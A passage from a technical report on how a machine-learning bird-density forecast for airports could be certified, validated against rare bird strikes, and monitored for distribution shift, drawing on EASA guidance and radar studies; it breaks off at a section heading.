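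| Category | Meaning | Example for the bird tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | An ordinary input inside the ODD | A dry October night with a light tailwind |
| Edge case | One condition at its limit | A wind of exactly 15 metres per second |
| Corner case | Several conditions at their limits together | The same wind at 25 °C on 31 May |
| Outlier | An input outside the ODD | Geese fleeing snow in January |
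| Novelty | An input that the ODD puts on the wrong side of its boundary | Nights after an unnoticed change to the radar |
| Inlier | A data-handling error that looks like a normal value | A rain shower stored as 45 birds per cubic kilometre |
| Singularity | An input inside the ODD where the output cannot be stable | A density so close to 40 that a tiny change flips the label |

Inliers are particularly dangerous for a bird forecast because 45 is a believable number, and a check for impossible values would let it through.

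### How a gap becomes a restriction

Rain echoes can look like birds, so in this example the developer removed from the training data every hour with rain within 25 kilometres. The model would still produce a label on a rainy night, but there would be no evidence that the label was accurate. The ODD therefore excludes rain. The tool must print "no forecast" when rain is near, and the airport's procedure must require staff to keep to their usual patrols.

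This restriction reduces the tool's benefit. Suppose it rains nearby in 20 of the year's 175 high-density hours. With FluxRGNN+'s hit rate of 53 percent, the tool would catch about 82 of the other 155 hours, instead of 93 of all 175. Its hit rate would be 53 percent within the ODD but only 47 percent over the year. An authority should ask for both figures, because otherwise a developer could improve the reported hit rate by excluding difficult conditions.

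The daytime gap is much larger. The ODD covers about 228 nights of roughly ten hours each, which is 2,280 of the year's 8,760 hours. For the other three-quarters of the year, including all daylight hours, when most strikes happen, the tool would have to print "no forecast" because there would be no evidence to support a "normal" label at noon.

A written ODD for the Dutch offshore forecast could have shown at once that the first six weeks of the 2022 test fell outside the months used for training.

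The developer can lift a restriction by filling the gap in the data. For rain, this would mean finding a reliable way to count birds during showers, then training and testing the model on data from those hours.

### What is wrong with bird data

EASA wants the developer to set requirements for every type of data before using it. These requirements cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling and protection from corruption, and whether it is recent enough and represents the conditions of use. If the data comes from someone else, such as a weather service, the developer may be able to treat the supplier's file as the origin, but still has to identify the file's flaws.

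#### Birds below the radar beam

A weather radar tilts its lowest beam slightly upwards, and the Earth's surface curves away beneath it. The height of the beam, with all distances in kilometres, is roughly

h = r · sin θ + r² / 17,000

where r is the distance from the radar and θ is the beam's angle above the horizon. The number 17,000 accounts for the curve of the Earth and the slight bending of the beam in air. For a beam one degree wide with its centre at 0.5 degrees, over flat ground, the heights are:

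| Distance from the radar | Bottom of the beam | Centre of the beam |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 40 m | 250 m |
| 50 km | 150 m | 580 m |
| 100 km | 590 m | 1,460 m |

The radar is 50 kilometres from the example airport and misses most of what flies there below 150 metres (about 500 feet), where most strikes happen.

In Colón and Long's Texas comparison, the AHAS warnings agreed best with the local bird radar's records at higher altitudes. The warnings cover everything within about 9.3 kilometres of the airfield. Some of the disagreement between the two systems may come from the historical averages in AHAS rather than from the weather radar. Colón and Long suggest that a bird radar adds most at airfields where many hazardous birds fly low in daylight, especially in the late afternoon.

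The example airport could use its own bird radar to measure bird activity near the runways, and the weather radar to detect approaching migrants. However, a new bird radar has no past records, so the developer would have to wait several years for a training set.

Gaps between radars cause further errors. Lippert, van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-informed inference of aerial animal movements from weather radar data*, trained a neural network to reconstruct simulated animal movements from three radars. When the radars covered about 64 percent of the area instead of all of it, the error in velocity roughly doubled and the error in density, measured on a logarithmic scale, nearly quadrupled. They used simulated data partly because nobody has a complete record of real movements for comparison.

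#### Rain, insects and hills

The filtering software makes mistakes when separating birds from rain, insects and fixed objects such as hills and buildings. Insects mostly drift with the wind, so one method subtracts the wind and discards anything that has little speed left. If the wind data are wrong, the filter can keep insects or delete birds.

Another filter removes echoes from fixed objects by deleting those with no measured speed towards or away from the radar. A weather radar measures only the part of a bird's motion that lies along the beam, v · cos φ, where v is the bird's speed and φ is the angle between its path and the beam. A flock that crosses the beam at a right angle therefore has a measured speed of zero, and the filter can delete it too.

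The measured speeds can also wrap around, which matters for models that learn from flight speeds. If a radar can measure at most 12 metres per second in either direction, it records a flock approaching at 15 metres per second as moving away at 9.

In 2022, Lippert and colleagues wrote that the available methods for separating biological echoes from others still needed adjustment and thorough evaluation for European radars. A developer should therefore test the filter separately, for example by having experts label several hundred radar images by hand and then reporting how many bird echoes the filter deletes and how much rain it keeps.

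#### Density without species

A weather radar measures how strongly a volume of air reflects its signal. The software divides this by the reflection it expects from one bird:

birds per km³ = reflecting area per km³ / reflecting area of one bird

A common value for the radar cross-section of a small songbird is 11 square centimetres. At that value, an echo of 440 square centimetres per cubic kilometre converts to 40 birds per cubic kilometre, and the tool labels that hour "high". If the echo came from ducks with a cross-section of 110 square centimetres each, there would be only four birds per cubic kilometre.

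If a model forecasts forty songbirds and four ducks arrive instead, the count is ten times too high, yet the ducks could still be the greater danger. Forty songbirds of 20 grams each weigh 0.8 kilograms in total, while four ducks of 1 kilogram each weigh 4 kilograms. An airport whose damaging strikes mostly involve geese may get little from a tool that counts songbirds well.

#### Strike reports as training data

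A developer could train the model on strike reports instead, which would avoid some of these problems but introduce worse ones. The example airport would have 25 reports a year at the US reporting rate in 2000 and 83 at the rate in 2024, although the rate of damaging strikes barely changed between those years. A model trained on the whole period could learn that the danger had tripled.

Strike reports also depend on how diligent staff are, so an airport that reports strikes on small birds looks more dangerous than one that does not. Each unreported strike leaves an hour wrongly labelled as safe in the training data. When staff find a dead bird beside the runway in the morning, they may not know the hour of the strike. Strike reports are useful for checking whether a forecast relates to real harm, but they are a poor substitute for bird counts in training.

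#### Too few mass movements

The heaviest bird movements may occur on only a few of the roughly 110 busy nights in the example airport's records. A developer can compensate by duplicating the busy hours in the training data until half the examples are "high". Agogino and colleagues note that a dataset balanced this way is biased by definition, because it no longer has real-world proportions. They consider this bias desirable when a model would otherwise ignore the rare class.

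The developer then has to correct the probabilities. In reality there are 175 high-density hours for every 8,585 others, so

real odds = odds from the balanced data × 175 / 8,585

If the balanced model gives a 90 percent chance of high density, or odds of 9 to 1, the corrected chance is only about 16 percent. An airport that saw the uncorrected figure would badly overestimate the risk.

Copying records from busy hours also doesn't add data from new conditions. If all the records of heavy migration come from nights with a north-east wind, copying them won't provide any examples of heavy migration in a westerly wind.

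### Can a developer show that the data are complete?

EASA suggests in its September 2026 paper that authorities ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected its datasets, and whether they are representative. Representativeness is difficult to show. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years looking for practical methods in EASA's *MLEAP* project (Machine Learning Application Approval), which finished in May 2024.

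Researchers identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. They grouped these into technical requirements that shape the operational design domain (ODD), the development process, and other aspects of data quality. They drew on more than 80 references and tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones. They then applied the methods to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and keeping drones away from other aircraft.

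None of the methods could isolate any of the factors. A poor result might come from missing conditions, bad labels or something else, and an expert would have to work out which. The methods gave some useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about speech.

A bird forecast's inputs are mostly a table of numbers, so the methods that worked for the drone task might help. But the drone model's developers could look up every right answer in the tables it was learning to reproduce, and nobody has such a table for how birds respond to the weather.

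The consortium that EASA hired recommends using both the operational design domain (ODD) and the trained model to improve the data. Before collecting data, the developer uses the ODD to list the conditions the data must cover. After training, the developer checks where the model goes wrong. If its errors cluster on September nights with an east wind, the dataset may contain too few of those nights.

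### Training the model and putting it into use

The training plan has to specify a measure of error, and this choice affects the forecasts for the busiest nights. A model that minimises average squared error tends to predict too few birds on those nights, because they are rare and hard to tell apart from moderately busy ones. The developer can give busy hours more weight, but this will probably cause more false alarms. The plan should explain why the chosen balance between underprediction and false alarms suits a tool used to send out patrols.

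A very simple model may miss real patterns, while a very complex one may fit past nights too closely and forecast new ones badly. Agogino and colleagues also see an advantage in models that people can inspect. A nearest-neighbour model bases each forecast on the most similar past cases. The wildlife manager could see that tonight's "high" came from three October nights and remember that one of them was full of rain echoes. Models this easy to inspect usually handle only simpler problems.

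Concept Paper Issue 02 limits unsupervised learning, where the training data are unlabelled, to the lowest levels of criticality for now. A developer who uses it to clean the live radar feed may therefore face a tighter limit than one who trains a model on hand-labelled echoes.

The developer divides the data into training data, validation data for adjusting the model, and test data that play no part in building it. EASA may accept some overlap between these sets for tools of low criticality. For a bird forecast, assigning each whole year to only one set is safer because neighbouring hours are similar.

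Checking the trained model includes testing its robustness, meaning that small changes in the input should not change its intended behaviour. The developer could shift the wind in each test hour by 1 metre per second and the temperature by 1 °C, then count how many labels change. Some changes near the threshold are unavoidable. If labels also change on nights with only 5 birds per cubic kilometre, something is wrong with the model.

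Then the developer turns the model into operational software, which can introduce new errors. The training data may have the wind in metres per second while the live feed uses knots, making every wind look almost twice as strong. The archive may use universal time while the airport uses local time, which would shift the forecast by an hour or two. To catch such errors, the developer runs the same hours of data through the original model and the operational software, starting from the original files, and investigates every difference.

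### What NASA's list of evidence adds

Agogino and colleagues group the necessary evidence under six headings: the system and its operating context, the requirements, the data, the model's performance, the architecture, and verification. Much of this matches EASA's process. They count a document as evidence only if it comes with a statement of fact that someone can check. For example, "the filter removed 96 of 100 hand-labelled showers" could be enough, whereas "we cleaned the radar data" would not.

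Under their heading on performance, the developer must explain how the chosen measure relates to safety, a requirement that a bird forecaster could easily overlook. A low average error does not show this relationship if most of the hours are quiet. The earlier safety assessment linked the two by converting missed hours into damaging strikes, but it relied on an invented strike rate.

The heading on architecture covers the parts around the model. If the model cannot handle rain, another part of the system has to keep data from rainy hours out of it. For verification, Agogino and colleagues suggest, among other methods, adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning program searches a simulation for conditions that make the model fail. For the bird tool, the second program could look for small changes to data from known mass-migration nights that turn a "high" forecast into a "normal"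 one.

The list is for neural networks in aircraft, and Agogino and colleagues do not say how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. An airport and its authority would still have to agree on that.

### The case against counting samples

The main criticism of this approach is that no number of samples can prove that the data cover the domain. The example airport's ODD covers eight calendar months and about ten hours a night. If the developer also divides the weather into eight wind directions, five wind speeds, five temperature ranges and four amounts of cloud, there are 64,000 combinations. Five years of data contain about 11,400 hours within the ODD. Even if every hour had a different combination, 82 percent of the combinations would have no data.

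Some combinations of conditions never occur in nature, and the developer could cover more of the rest by using broader ranges. But then a single calm night might count as evidence for a whole range of winds. The developer may also have left out a condition that matters. If farmers start flooding a field beside the approach path, the birds may change their habits while every value in the table stays within its limits. Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that data can be complete in this sense only if people have identified all the relevant conditions.

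Their answer is that the developer doesn't need to see every combination. What matters is how much worse the model performs on new inputs than on its training data, which they call the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = error in use − error on the training data

Nobody knows beforehand how large the model's error will be in use, so the developer estimates it from test data. The developer sets a limit on the gap between this error and the error on the training data, checks the gap at each stage, and checks it again with data from actual use. Suppose the average error is 30 birds per cubic kilometre on the training data and 34 on the test data, and the limit on the gap is 5. The gap is 4, so the model passes. If the error in its first autumn of use is 45, the gap has grown to 15 and the developer has to find out why.

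This is a reasonable answer for average performance if the test nights resemble the nights when people will use the tool. It is less convincing for rare mass movements, because thousands of quiet hours can keep the average error low even if the model misses the few nights when they happen. Researchers have derived mathematical upper limits on the gap, but these don't solve the problem either. The MLEAP researchers warn that some of the measures behind these limits improve as performance on new data gets worse.

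This uncertainty matters most to an airport that wants to cut patrols, because it would rely on the model in the conditions where the model has the fewest examples.

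## How can the forecast be validated when bird strikes are rare?

The example airport has only four damaging bird strikes a year, so counting them is a very slow way to find out whether a forecast helps. A supplier who says that a forecast works could be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the forecast predicts birds, that strikes are more common when there are many birds, or that acting on the forecast reduces strikes.

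No regulator has set a pass mark for any of these tests, so an airport and its authority have to agree on them, preferably before anyone sees the results.

### Does the forecast predict birds?

Suppose that a year of tests at the example airport gives a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With 175 high-density hours and 8,585 normal ones, that means

correct warnings = 0.80 × 175 = 140

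false warnings = 0.05 × 8,585 ≈ 429

| Label | Hours with high density | Hours with normal density | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 140 | 429 | 569 |
| "Normal" | 35 | 8,156 | 8,191 |
| Total | 175 | 8,585 | 8,760 |

Only about one warning in four is right, because the 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to 49 times as many hours as the hit rate does.

The share of correct warnings also varies by location. Van Gasteren and colleagues counted the hours at BIRDTAM levels 7 and 8 at two weather radars 240 kilometres apart, and found 77 a year at De Bilt in the Netherlands and 188 at Wideumont in the Belgian Ardennes. If a forecast had the same hit rate and false-alarm rate at both sites, about one warning in eight would be correct at De Bilt and about one in four at Wideumont.

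A developer can also make the false-alarm rate look better by counting easy hours outside the tool's operational design domain. The example tool's domain covers only about 2,280 hours a year. If all 429 false warnings fell in those hours, the false-alarm rate within the domain would be 20 percent. The rate drops to 5 percent only because the calculation includes thousands of hours for which the tool should print "no forecast". An authority should ask for the counts in the table as well as the percentages.

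#### Calibration and the Brier score

A label of "high" doesn't show the model's confidence. If the tool gave a probability instead, the airport could choose its own threshold, perhaps a low one for putting staff on call and a higher one for sending them out. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the hours given a 25 percent chance of high density turn out to have it. To check this, the developer groups the forecasts by probability and compares each group with the radar measurements.

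The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, measures the average squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of hours, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if density was high and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0. The table below gives the scores for the example airport.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0 percent | 0.0200 |
| Always 2 percent, the average for the year | 0.0196 |
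| The tool, with "high" meaning 100 percent and "normal" 0 percent | 0.0530 |
| The tool, with "high" meaning 25 percent and "normal" 0.4 percent | 0.0160 |

The last two rows describe the same labels. If people read them as certainties, the tool scores much worse than a program that never warns. If the labels are read as accurate probabilities, it scores 18 percent better than the yearly average. The tool therefore provides useful information, but staff need to know that "high" means a one-in-four chance.

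Like average error, the Brier score mostly reflects quiet hours, so the developer should report it alongside the hit rate for the busiest nights.

#### What a simple forecast could do

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that the learned model has to beat. One baseline is the seasonal average for the date and hour. If the model can't beat that average, the weather data don't improve the forecast. Kranstauber and colleagues used a baseline of this kind in *Ensemble predictions are essential for accurate bird migration forecasts*.

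Another baseline assumes that bird density will stay at its last observed value. This is very hard to beat over short periods. Suppose that each of the airport's 22 busy nights has one unbroken run of about eight dense hours. A next-hour forecast that repeats the current radar reading would miss the first hour of each run and give one false warning after the run ends. It would catch 153 of the 175 dense hours, a hit rate of 87 percent, with 22 false warnings a year. The learned tool, with a hit rate of 80 percent and 429 false warnings, would be useless for forecasting the next hour.

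A wildlife manager who plans the night shift at noon can't use a reading from 11 p.m. and could only assume that tonight will be like last night. If one busy night in three followed another, that assumption would catch about a third of them, and the learned tool would be far better. The baseline must therefore forecast as far ahead as the tool does, using only data available when the forecast is made.

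The wildlife manager's own guess is worth recording too. In the 2022 Dutch offshore test, expert ornithologists did better than the model.

#### Tests on other years and other places

The developer should leave whole years out of training and should not use the final test year to make any choice about the model, including which version to submit.

A model may also have to work at an airport where it has no history. Birds differ between places as well as between years. Van Gasteren and colleagues report that local birds such as gulls, buzzards and swifts would have triggered BIRDTAM warnings of level 5 or 6 in 39 percent of daytime service hours from March to July at De Bilt, but in 4 percent at Wideumont. Bradarić and colleagues note that land birds may choose different routes, heights and departure times when they have to cross the sea. A test at inland radars would therefore be weak evidence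 that a model works at a coastal airport.

A supplier who wants to sell the same model to many airports should leave each test airport out of training completely. This is particularly important for models that rely heavily on the time of year. Kraal and colleagues say the Dutch offshore model did poorly outside the months in its training data because season was one of its strongest predictors. A model could do poorly for the same reason at an airport where migration peaks two weeks later than at the airports it was trained on.

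#### How many busy nights a test needs

The airport has 175 high-density hours a year, but hours in the same night share the same weather and the same wave of birds, so counting nights as separate tests of the forecast is safer than counting hours.

Suppose the airport wants 95 percent confidence that the tool misses fewer than 5 percent of busy nights. If the true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of n nights without a miss would be 0.95ⁿ. The test needs enough nights to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

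n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The tool has to catch about 60 busy nights in a row, which takes nearly three years at 22 such nights a year. If the test allows one miss, it requires 93 nights, or more than four years. The airport must also decide beforehand what counts as catching a night, such as a warning for at least half of that night's dense hours.

Even a tool that misses only one night in a hundred on average would have a 45 percent chance of failing this test. A tool that catches 80 percent of nights would almost certainly fail within a few weeks of the start of migration.

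For such a tool, it makes more sense to estimate the hit rate than to demand perfection. The usual approximate 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured hit rate. After three years and 66 busy nights, a measured rate of 80 percent could mean anything from about 70 to 90 percent. If busy nights often follow each other under the same weather system, they are not fully independent and the real range is wider.

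### Are strikes more common when there are many birds?

The total number of birds can be a poor guide to the number of strikes. *Analysis of Risk-Based Operational Bird Strike Prevention* used bird tracks that came partly from radar and partly from a model. Birds below 200 metres made up only 7 percent of the tracks but caused 79 percent of the simulated strikes. The rest flew between 200 and 1,000 metres. In the simulations of a busy runway, the days with the lowest strike risk had the most birds in the air. A forecast of birds between 150 and 2,000 metres, like the example tool's, could be accurate and still be of little use for predicting strikes.

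The type of bird also matters. In the air force records that van Gasteren and colleagues examined, most strikes away from airfields happened between March and October, but the share that caused damage was highest between November and March. The researchers attribute this to heavy water birds that winter in the region. Nearly all the aircraft these air forces lost to bird strikes had hit species weighing more than 500 grams. The example tool gives no forecast from December to mid-February.

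An airport can test the link by comparing strike rates:

rate ratio = (strikes ÷ movements in high-density hours) / (strikes ÷ movements in other hours)

The forecast can be validated without waiting for new strikes, by matching old strike records to archived radar data. If traffic were even around the clock, hours of high bird density would contain 2 percent of all movements. If density made no difference to strike risk, about 0.4 of the 20 damaging strikes in five years would fall in those hours. The earlier safety assessment assumed that one in four damaging strikes, or five of the 20, would.

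Three or more strikes in those hours would have a probability of less than 1 percent by chance. If the assumption is right, five years of records have an 88 percent chance of containing at least three. If dense hours are only three times as dangerous as others, that chance falls to 11 percent, and the airport would need far more data.

It is better to compare the dense hours with other night hours in the same months than with the whole year. Most strikes happen by day and most of the dense hours come at night, so a whole-year comparison would confuse the effect of bird density with the effect of daylight. Strikes with an unknown time have to be left out of the calculation, and the airport should report how many there were.

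Near misses could supply more data. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Air Traffic Control Advisory System for the Prevention of Bird Strikes*, Metz argues that near misses are at least as important as collisions for estimating the risk. A bird radar could count how often a bird passes within, say, 50 metres of an aircraft. The count should separate birds by size, because hitting a goose can do much more damage than hitting a swallow.

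### Does acting on the forecast reduce strikes?

This is the claim that matters most for safety and the hardest one to test. The simplest method is to compare the number of damaging strikes before and after an airport starts using the tool. If strikes occur independently at a steady average rate, the number of years needed in each period is about

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly strikes before and after. The value 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of seeing a change in either direction when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real.

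| Damaging strikes per year | Reduction | Years needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 2.2 | 45 percent | 15 |
| From 4 to 3 | 25 percent | 55 |
| From 4 to 3.6 | 10 percent | 373 |

The last row is the most realistic for this airport. The tool would prevent 0.4 damaging strikes a year, assuming a hit rate of 80 percent, one damaging strike a year in dense hours, and extra patrols that prevent half of the strikes in correctly forecast hours.

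Even the 30 years in the first row are too long, because in that time airlines would replace their aircraft, bird populations would rise or fall, and farmers would change their crops. Any of these changes could cause a difference between the two periods.

Counting all reported strikes gives a larger sample, but better reporting could hide even a large fall in actual strikes. According to *The Bird Strike Challenge*, the share of bird strikes on US commercial aircraft that were reported rose from 41 percent in 1990 to 91 percent in 2013. If actual strikes fell by 45 percent while reporting improved that much, reported strikes would still rise by 22 percent.

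Military records also suffer from underreporting. Dekker and Buurma (2005), in *Mandatory Reporting of Bird Strikes in Europe*, write that the Dutch air force knew of 55 strikes in 2004 but had official reports of only 9. Staff found the rest by asking pilots after flights and identifying bird remains.

#### Where the 45 percent comes from

The best-known evidence that warnings work is van Gasteren and colleagues' figure that strikes are 45 percent less frequent in countries with warning systems. It comes from a comparison of four air forces between 1991 and 2000, with data from a 2005 conference paper by Arie Dekker and Hans van Gasteren.

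| Air force | Warning system | Damaging strikes per 10,000 flying hours |
|---|---|---|
| France | No | 6.59 |
| Britain | No | 8.34 |
| Germany | Yes | 4.84 |
| Netherlands | Yes | 3.35 |

The calculation is

1 − (4.84 + 3.35) / (6.59 + 8.34) = 0.45

The result depends heavily on which countries are compared. Germany's rate is 27 percent lower than France's, while the Dutch rate is 60 percent lower than Britain's. Weighting each air force by its flying hours, inferred from the study's cost estimates, reduces the difference to about 40 percent. The comparison omits Belgium and Denmark, which also had warning systems. With only four air forces, the two with warnings would have a one-in-six chance of having the two lowest rates even if the warnings did nothing.

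Britain's high rate and part of Germany's low one could also come from where and how low the pilots flew. Buurma and Dekker (1996), in *EURBASE*, a paper on the European military strike database, wrote that the British air force did a lot of very low-altitude training in coastal areas, which probably raised its rate. Extremely low flying over Germany was declining in the same years, and they cautioned that this made the effect of warnings harder to see.

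The database cannot settle this because the quality of its data varied greatly between air forces, as Dekker (1998) found in *EURBASE, Limitations and Opportunities*. Flying hours were recorded only as yearly totals, at best by aircraft type, so nobody could use them to calculate strikes per hour flown below 1,000 feet. The French air force reported only strikes that caused damage, while the Dutch also recorded smears of blood on the aircraft. Comparing only damaging strikes, as van Gasteren and colleagues did, avoids most of this difference in reporting, provided that the air forces define damage the same way.

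The Dutch record over time gives better support. In 1989 the air force introduced ROBIN, a system that extracted bird movements directly from military radar. Buurma and Dekker compared strike rates in five air forces in the five years before and after. Rates fell in four of the five, and the Dutch decrease was the most significant. Dutch strikes became less frequent both above and below 1,000 feet. German strikes became less frequent below 1,000 feet but more frequent above it, which would fit German pilots having just started to fly higher. Buurma and Dekker thought flight restrictions on nights of heavy migration might explain the Dutch result.

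But the Netherlands had had an electronic warning system since 1978, and its damaging strike rate in the 1980s was still 8.5 per 10,000 hours, higher than Britain's rate without warnings in the following decade. The Dutch rate fell to 3.1 in the 1990s and 0.9 after 2010. Having a warning system was evidently not enough to produce a low rate. The rate may have fallen because ROBIN made the warnings much better, because the air force changed its flying, or both.

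Israel's experience also supports restrictions. Its air force introduced "Bird-Plagued Zones", areas with a heavy risk of strikes, in 1983, and the share of strikes that caused damage fell by 81 percent. Better reporting of harmless strikes could explain part of that fall, but the number of damaging strikes also dropped, from 185 in the 1970s to 56 in the 1980s. Israel keeps its flying hours secret, so strikes per flying hour cannot be compared. It lost seven fighters to birds between 1968 and 1997 and none from 1998 to 2016, after it had expanded the zones. However, the expansion followed two severe accidents, and a quieter period is likely after a bad one even if nothing changes.

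Together, these records make it likely that restricting low military flights on the advice of a good radar system prevents strikes, but they don't show that it prevents 45 percent of them. In conference slides, van Gasteren and colleagues called the difference between countries a "reduction" and estimated that France and Britain could each have saved about $5 million a year with equally effective systems. The comparison can't establish that warnings caused the difference.

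The Dutch air force's low strike rate in the 1990s is weak evidence for a civil airport's forecast. The strikes involved fast jets away from their airfields, and the response was to close airspace. The air force did not start using a forecast model until 2001, so the low rate came from measurements of birds already in the air rather than forecasts.

#### Simulated departure delays

A simulation can repeat the same day with and without the warnings, which no airport can do. Isabel Metz and her colleagues did this for the Delft and German system of delaying take-offs.

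In *The Efficacy of Operational Bird Strike Prevention* (2021), Metz, Ellerbroek and colleagues simulated a single-runway airport with 500 or 900 flights a day, all by Airbus A320s. They combined 8,000 flight plans with three sets of bird movements to make 24,000 scenarios. Tracks of low-flying birds came from a bird radar at Eindhoven airport. For heights up to 1,000 metres, the researchers generated artificial tracks from bird densities supplied by a Dutch weather radar.

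Before each take-off, the program compared the aircraft's path with the paths of the birds already in the air. If a bird would enter a small protected zone around the aircraft, the program delayed the departure by at least five seconds. The researchers assumed perfect prediction, so the program used the exact path each of these birds would fly.

The program reduced strikes from 63.26 to 1.76 per 10,000 departures. Among flights not already delayed by an earlier aircraft, it prevented 99.33 percent of strikes. Most of the remaining strikes involved birds that took off after the aircraft had started rolling. Preventing one strike took eight delays on average, and the mean delay was 158 seconds. When traffic was heavy and there were many birds, 15 percent of flights were late, and the longest delay was about 36 minutes.

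These numbers are upper limits on what the idea could achieve. The simulation produces about three times too many strikes, largely because its birds don't dodge aircraft. It also assumes that controllers and pilots follow every instruction, which only trials with real controllers could test.

In *Analysis of Risk-Based Operational Bird Strike Prevention*, Metz and her colleagues replaced the perfect prediction with a program that extended each bird's past track in a straight line and estimated the probability of a collision. The program delayed a take-off only for birds about to cross the extended centre line of the runway, and only if the collision probability was at least 30 percent and the impact energy was at least 30 percent of a value from the engine certification tests. The researchers ran 9,600 scenarios and checked the result on 2,400 more, with birds from other days in the same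 weeks.

| Version | Scenarios | Strikes per 10,000 flights without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction (departures only) | 24,000 | 63.26 | 1.76 |
| Straight-line prediction, main test | 9,600 | 57.80 | 58.02 |
| Straight-line prediction, second test | 2,400 | 43.14 | 43.05 |

The changes in the last two rows, a rise of 0.4 percent and a fall of 0.2 percent, amount to no effect. The program assigned a collision probability close to zero to most of the birds that later hit an aircraft. It predicted their direction fairly well, but not their speed. The predicted arrival time could be off by up to 20 seconds even for correct warnings, and by up to 60 seconds for false ones.

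A warning can be correct without making flying safer. Among the flights that the researchers could compare directly, all 139 correctly delayed aircraft in the main test avoided the bird that the program had warned about, but three hit a different bird. The delays also pushed back later aircraft, some of which then hit birds they would otherwise have missed. Moving an aircraft that would have departed safely can only add risk. A test of such a system has to count strikes on all flights, because counting only the prevented collisions would have made this system look like a success.

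An hourly "high" label is much too coarse to guide delays of a few seconds, so neither simulation is evidence for the example tool. The researchers recommend training models on several years of local bird movements, and a new model could be tested in the same simulation before any controller sees it.

### A shadow trial and a staged introduction

The example airport can't wait 30 years, but it can fill some of the gaps in stages. No regulator requires the stages proposed below.

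| Stage | What staff do with the forecast | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past years | Nothing | Whether the tool predicts birds better than the baselines |
| Shadow trial | Nothing | Whether it still does so with live data |
| Extra patrols on randomly chosen nights | Add patrols, never remove them | Whether the patrols reduce near misses |
| Random introduction at many airports | Add patrols | Whether damaging strikes fall |

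The replay uses years that the developer left out of training and the weather forecasts available at the time. It is quick and cheap, but it can miss practical faults such as a late data feed.

In a shadow trial, the tool runs on live data while nobody acts on its output. The computer stores each forecast with its time of issue, so nobody can alter it afterwards. The model must not change during the trial, because correct forecasts from an old version are not evidence for a new one. The airport also records missing forecasts, since a tool that produces none on stormy nights could otherwise look better than it is.

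Withholding the forecast from the wildlife staff also protects the measurements. If staff sent out patrols after every "high" label, the patrols might scare the birds away and make a correct warning look false. Staff would also find more birds on nights when they expected them and searched harder, which would make the tool look better than it is. A bird radar that runs every night avoids the second problem. It should be separate from the weather radar that feeds the tool, because otherwise the forecast and the check could both mistake a rain shower for birds, and the false warning would be counted as correct.

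The trial should cover at least one spring and one autumn. That gives only about 22 busy nights, but nights from the replay can count towards the 60 if they were not in the model's training data and the model used real weather forecasts. If the live results are clearly worse than the replay, the replay nights should not count, and the airport should expect the trial to take about three years.

After that, staff can start using the tool to add patrols. The computer could randomly assign each night with a "high" label to have either the usual patrols or the usual patrols plus an extra one. Random assignment should even out weather and season between the two groups of nights.

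The trial should count near misses, which are common enough to show whether the extra patrol helps. Suppose a busy night averages ten near misses without the patrol and seven with it. The formula used for strikes, applied to nights instead of years, gives about 15 nights in each group. The tool would identify about 18 busy nights a year, so the trial would take less than two years. But near-miss counts vary more from night to night than the formula assumes. If the variance were three times as large, the trial would need about 90 nights in total, or five years.

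Fewer near misses would be encouraging, but they might not mean fewer damaging strikes, because the patrols might move only small birds near the ground and leave the dangerous flocks above them. Only strike counts can show whether damaging strikes have fallen, and one airport has too few strikes to detect a change by itself. To detect a fall from 4 to 3.6 damaging strikes a year per airport, about 150 similar airports would have to take part for five years, with a randomly chosen half using the tool.

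False warnings create unnecessary work at every stage where staff act, and deciding in two steps can reduce it. Hoekstra, Bradarić and Kranstauber (2026) describe how Dutch bird forecasts start a decision process for offshore wind farms about 48 hours ahead, which gives operators time to prepare for a possible shutdown. The airport could similarly put extra staff on call when the tool prints "high" and send them out only if the evening's radar shows birds coming. The trial would then have to test the forecast and the radar check together, because the airport would use them together.

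## How would operators notice that the forecast has become unreliable?

A bird forecast that passed every test can become unreliable without any change to its software. The weather data may come from a new weather model, bird numbers may fall, or the birds may start flying on different nights. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the data the forecast model receives in use and the data it was trained and tested on. The tool keeps displaying "high" and "normal" as before, so operators have to check for shifts deliberately.

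### What can change

The model has learned a relation between its inputs x, such as wind, temperature and date, and the bird density y. The probability of any combination of the two is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), which is how often each set of inputs occurs. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which is how likely each bird density is under those inputs.

#### Changed inputs

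In 2017 the Dutch weather service replaced its radar at De Bilt with one at Herwijnen, about 30 kilometres further south. The new radar also sends its pulses in two orientations, which helps software separate birds from rain. After the change, a model trained on counts from the old radar would have received different counts for the same migration.

If a replacement radar stood 80 kilometres from the example airport instead of 50, the bottom of its beam would pass over the airport at about 380 metres instead of 150, and the counts would miss all the birds between those heights. Much smaller changes also affect the counts. A calibration change of one decibel, the unit radar engineers use for echo strength, raises the measured echo by 26 percent (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26), so an hour with 32 birds per cubic kilometre would be recorded as 40 and classed as high density.

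Weather data also change. In June 2023 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts refined the grid of its ensemble forecasts from 18 to 9 kilometres. Better weather forecasts may not improve bird forecasts, because a bird model may have learned to compensate for the old errors. The switch from reanalysis to forecasts made Jimenez and colleagues' model clearly less accurate, but an ordinary upgrade should do less harm because it does not make the weather data worse.

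#### Changed bird numbers

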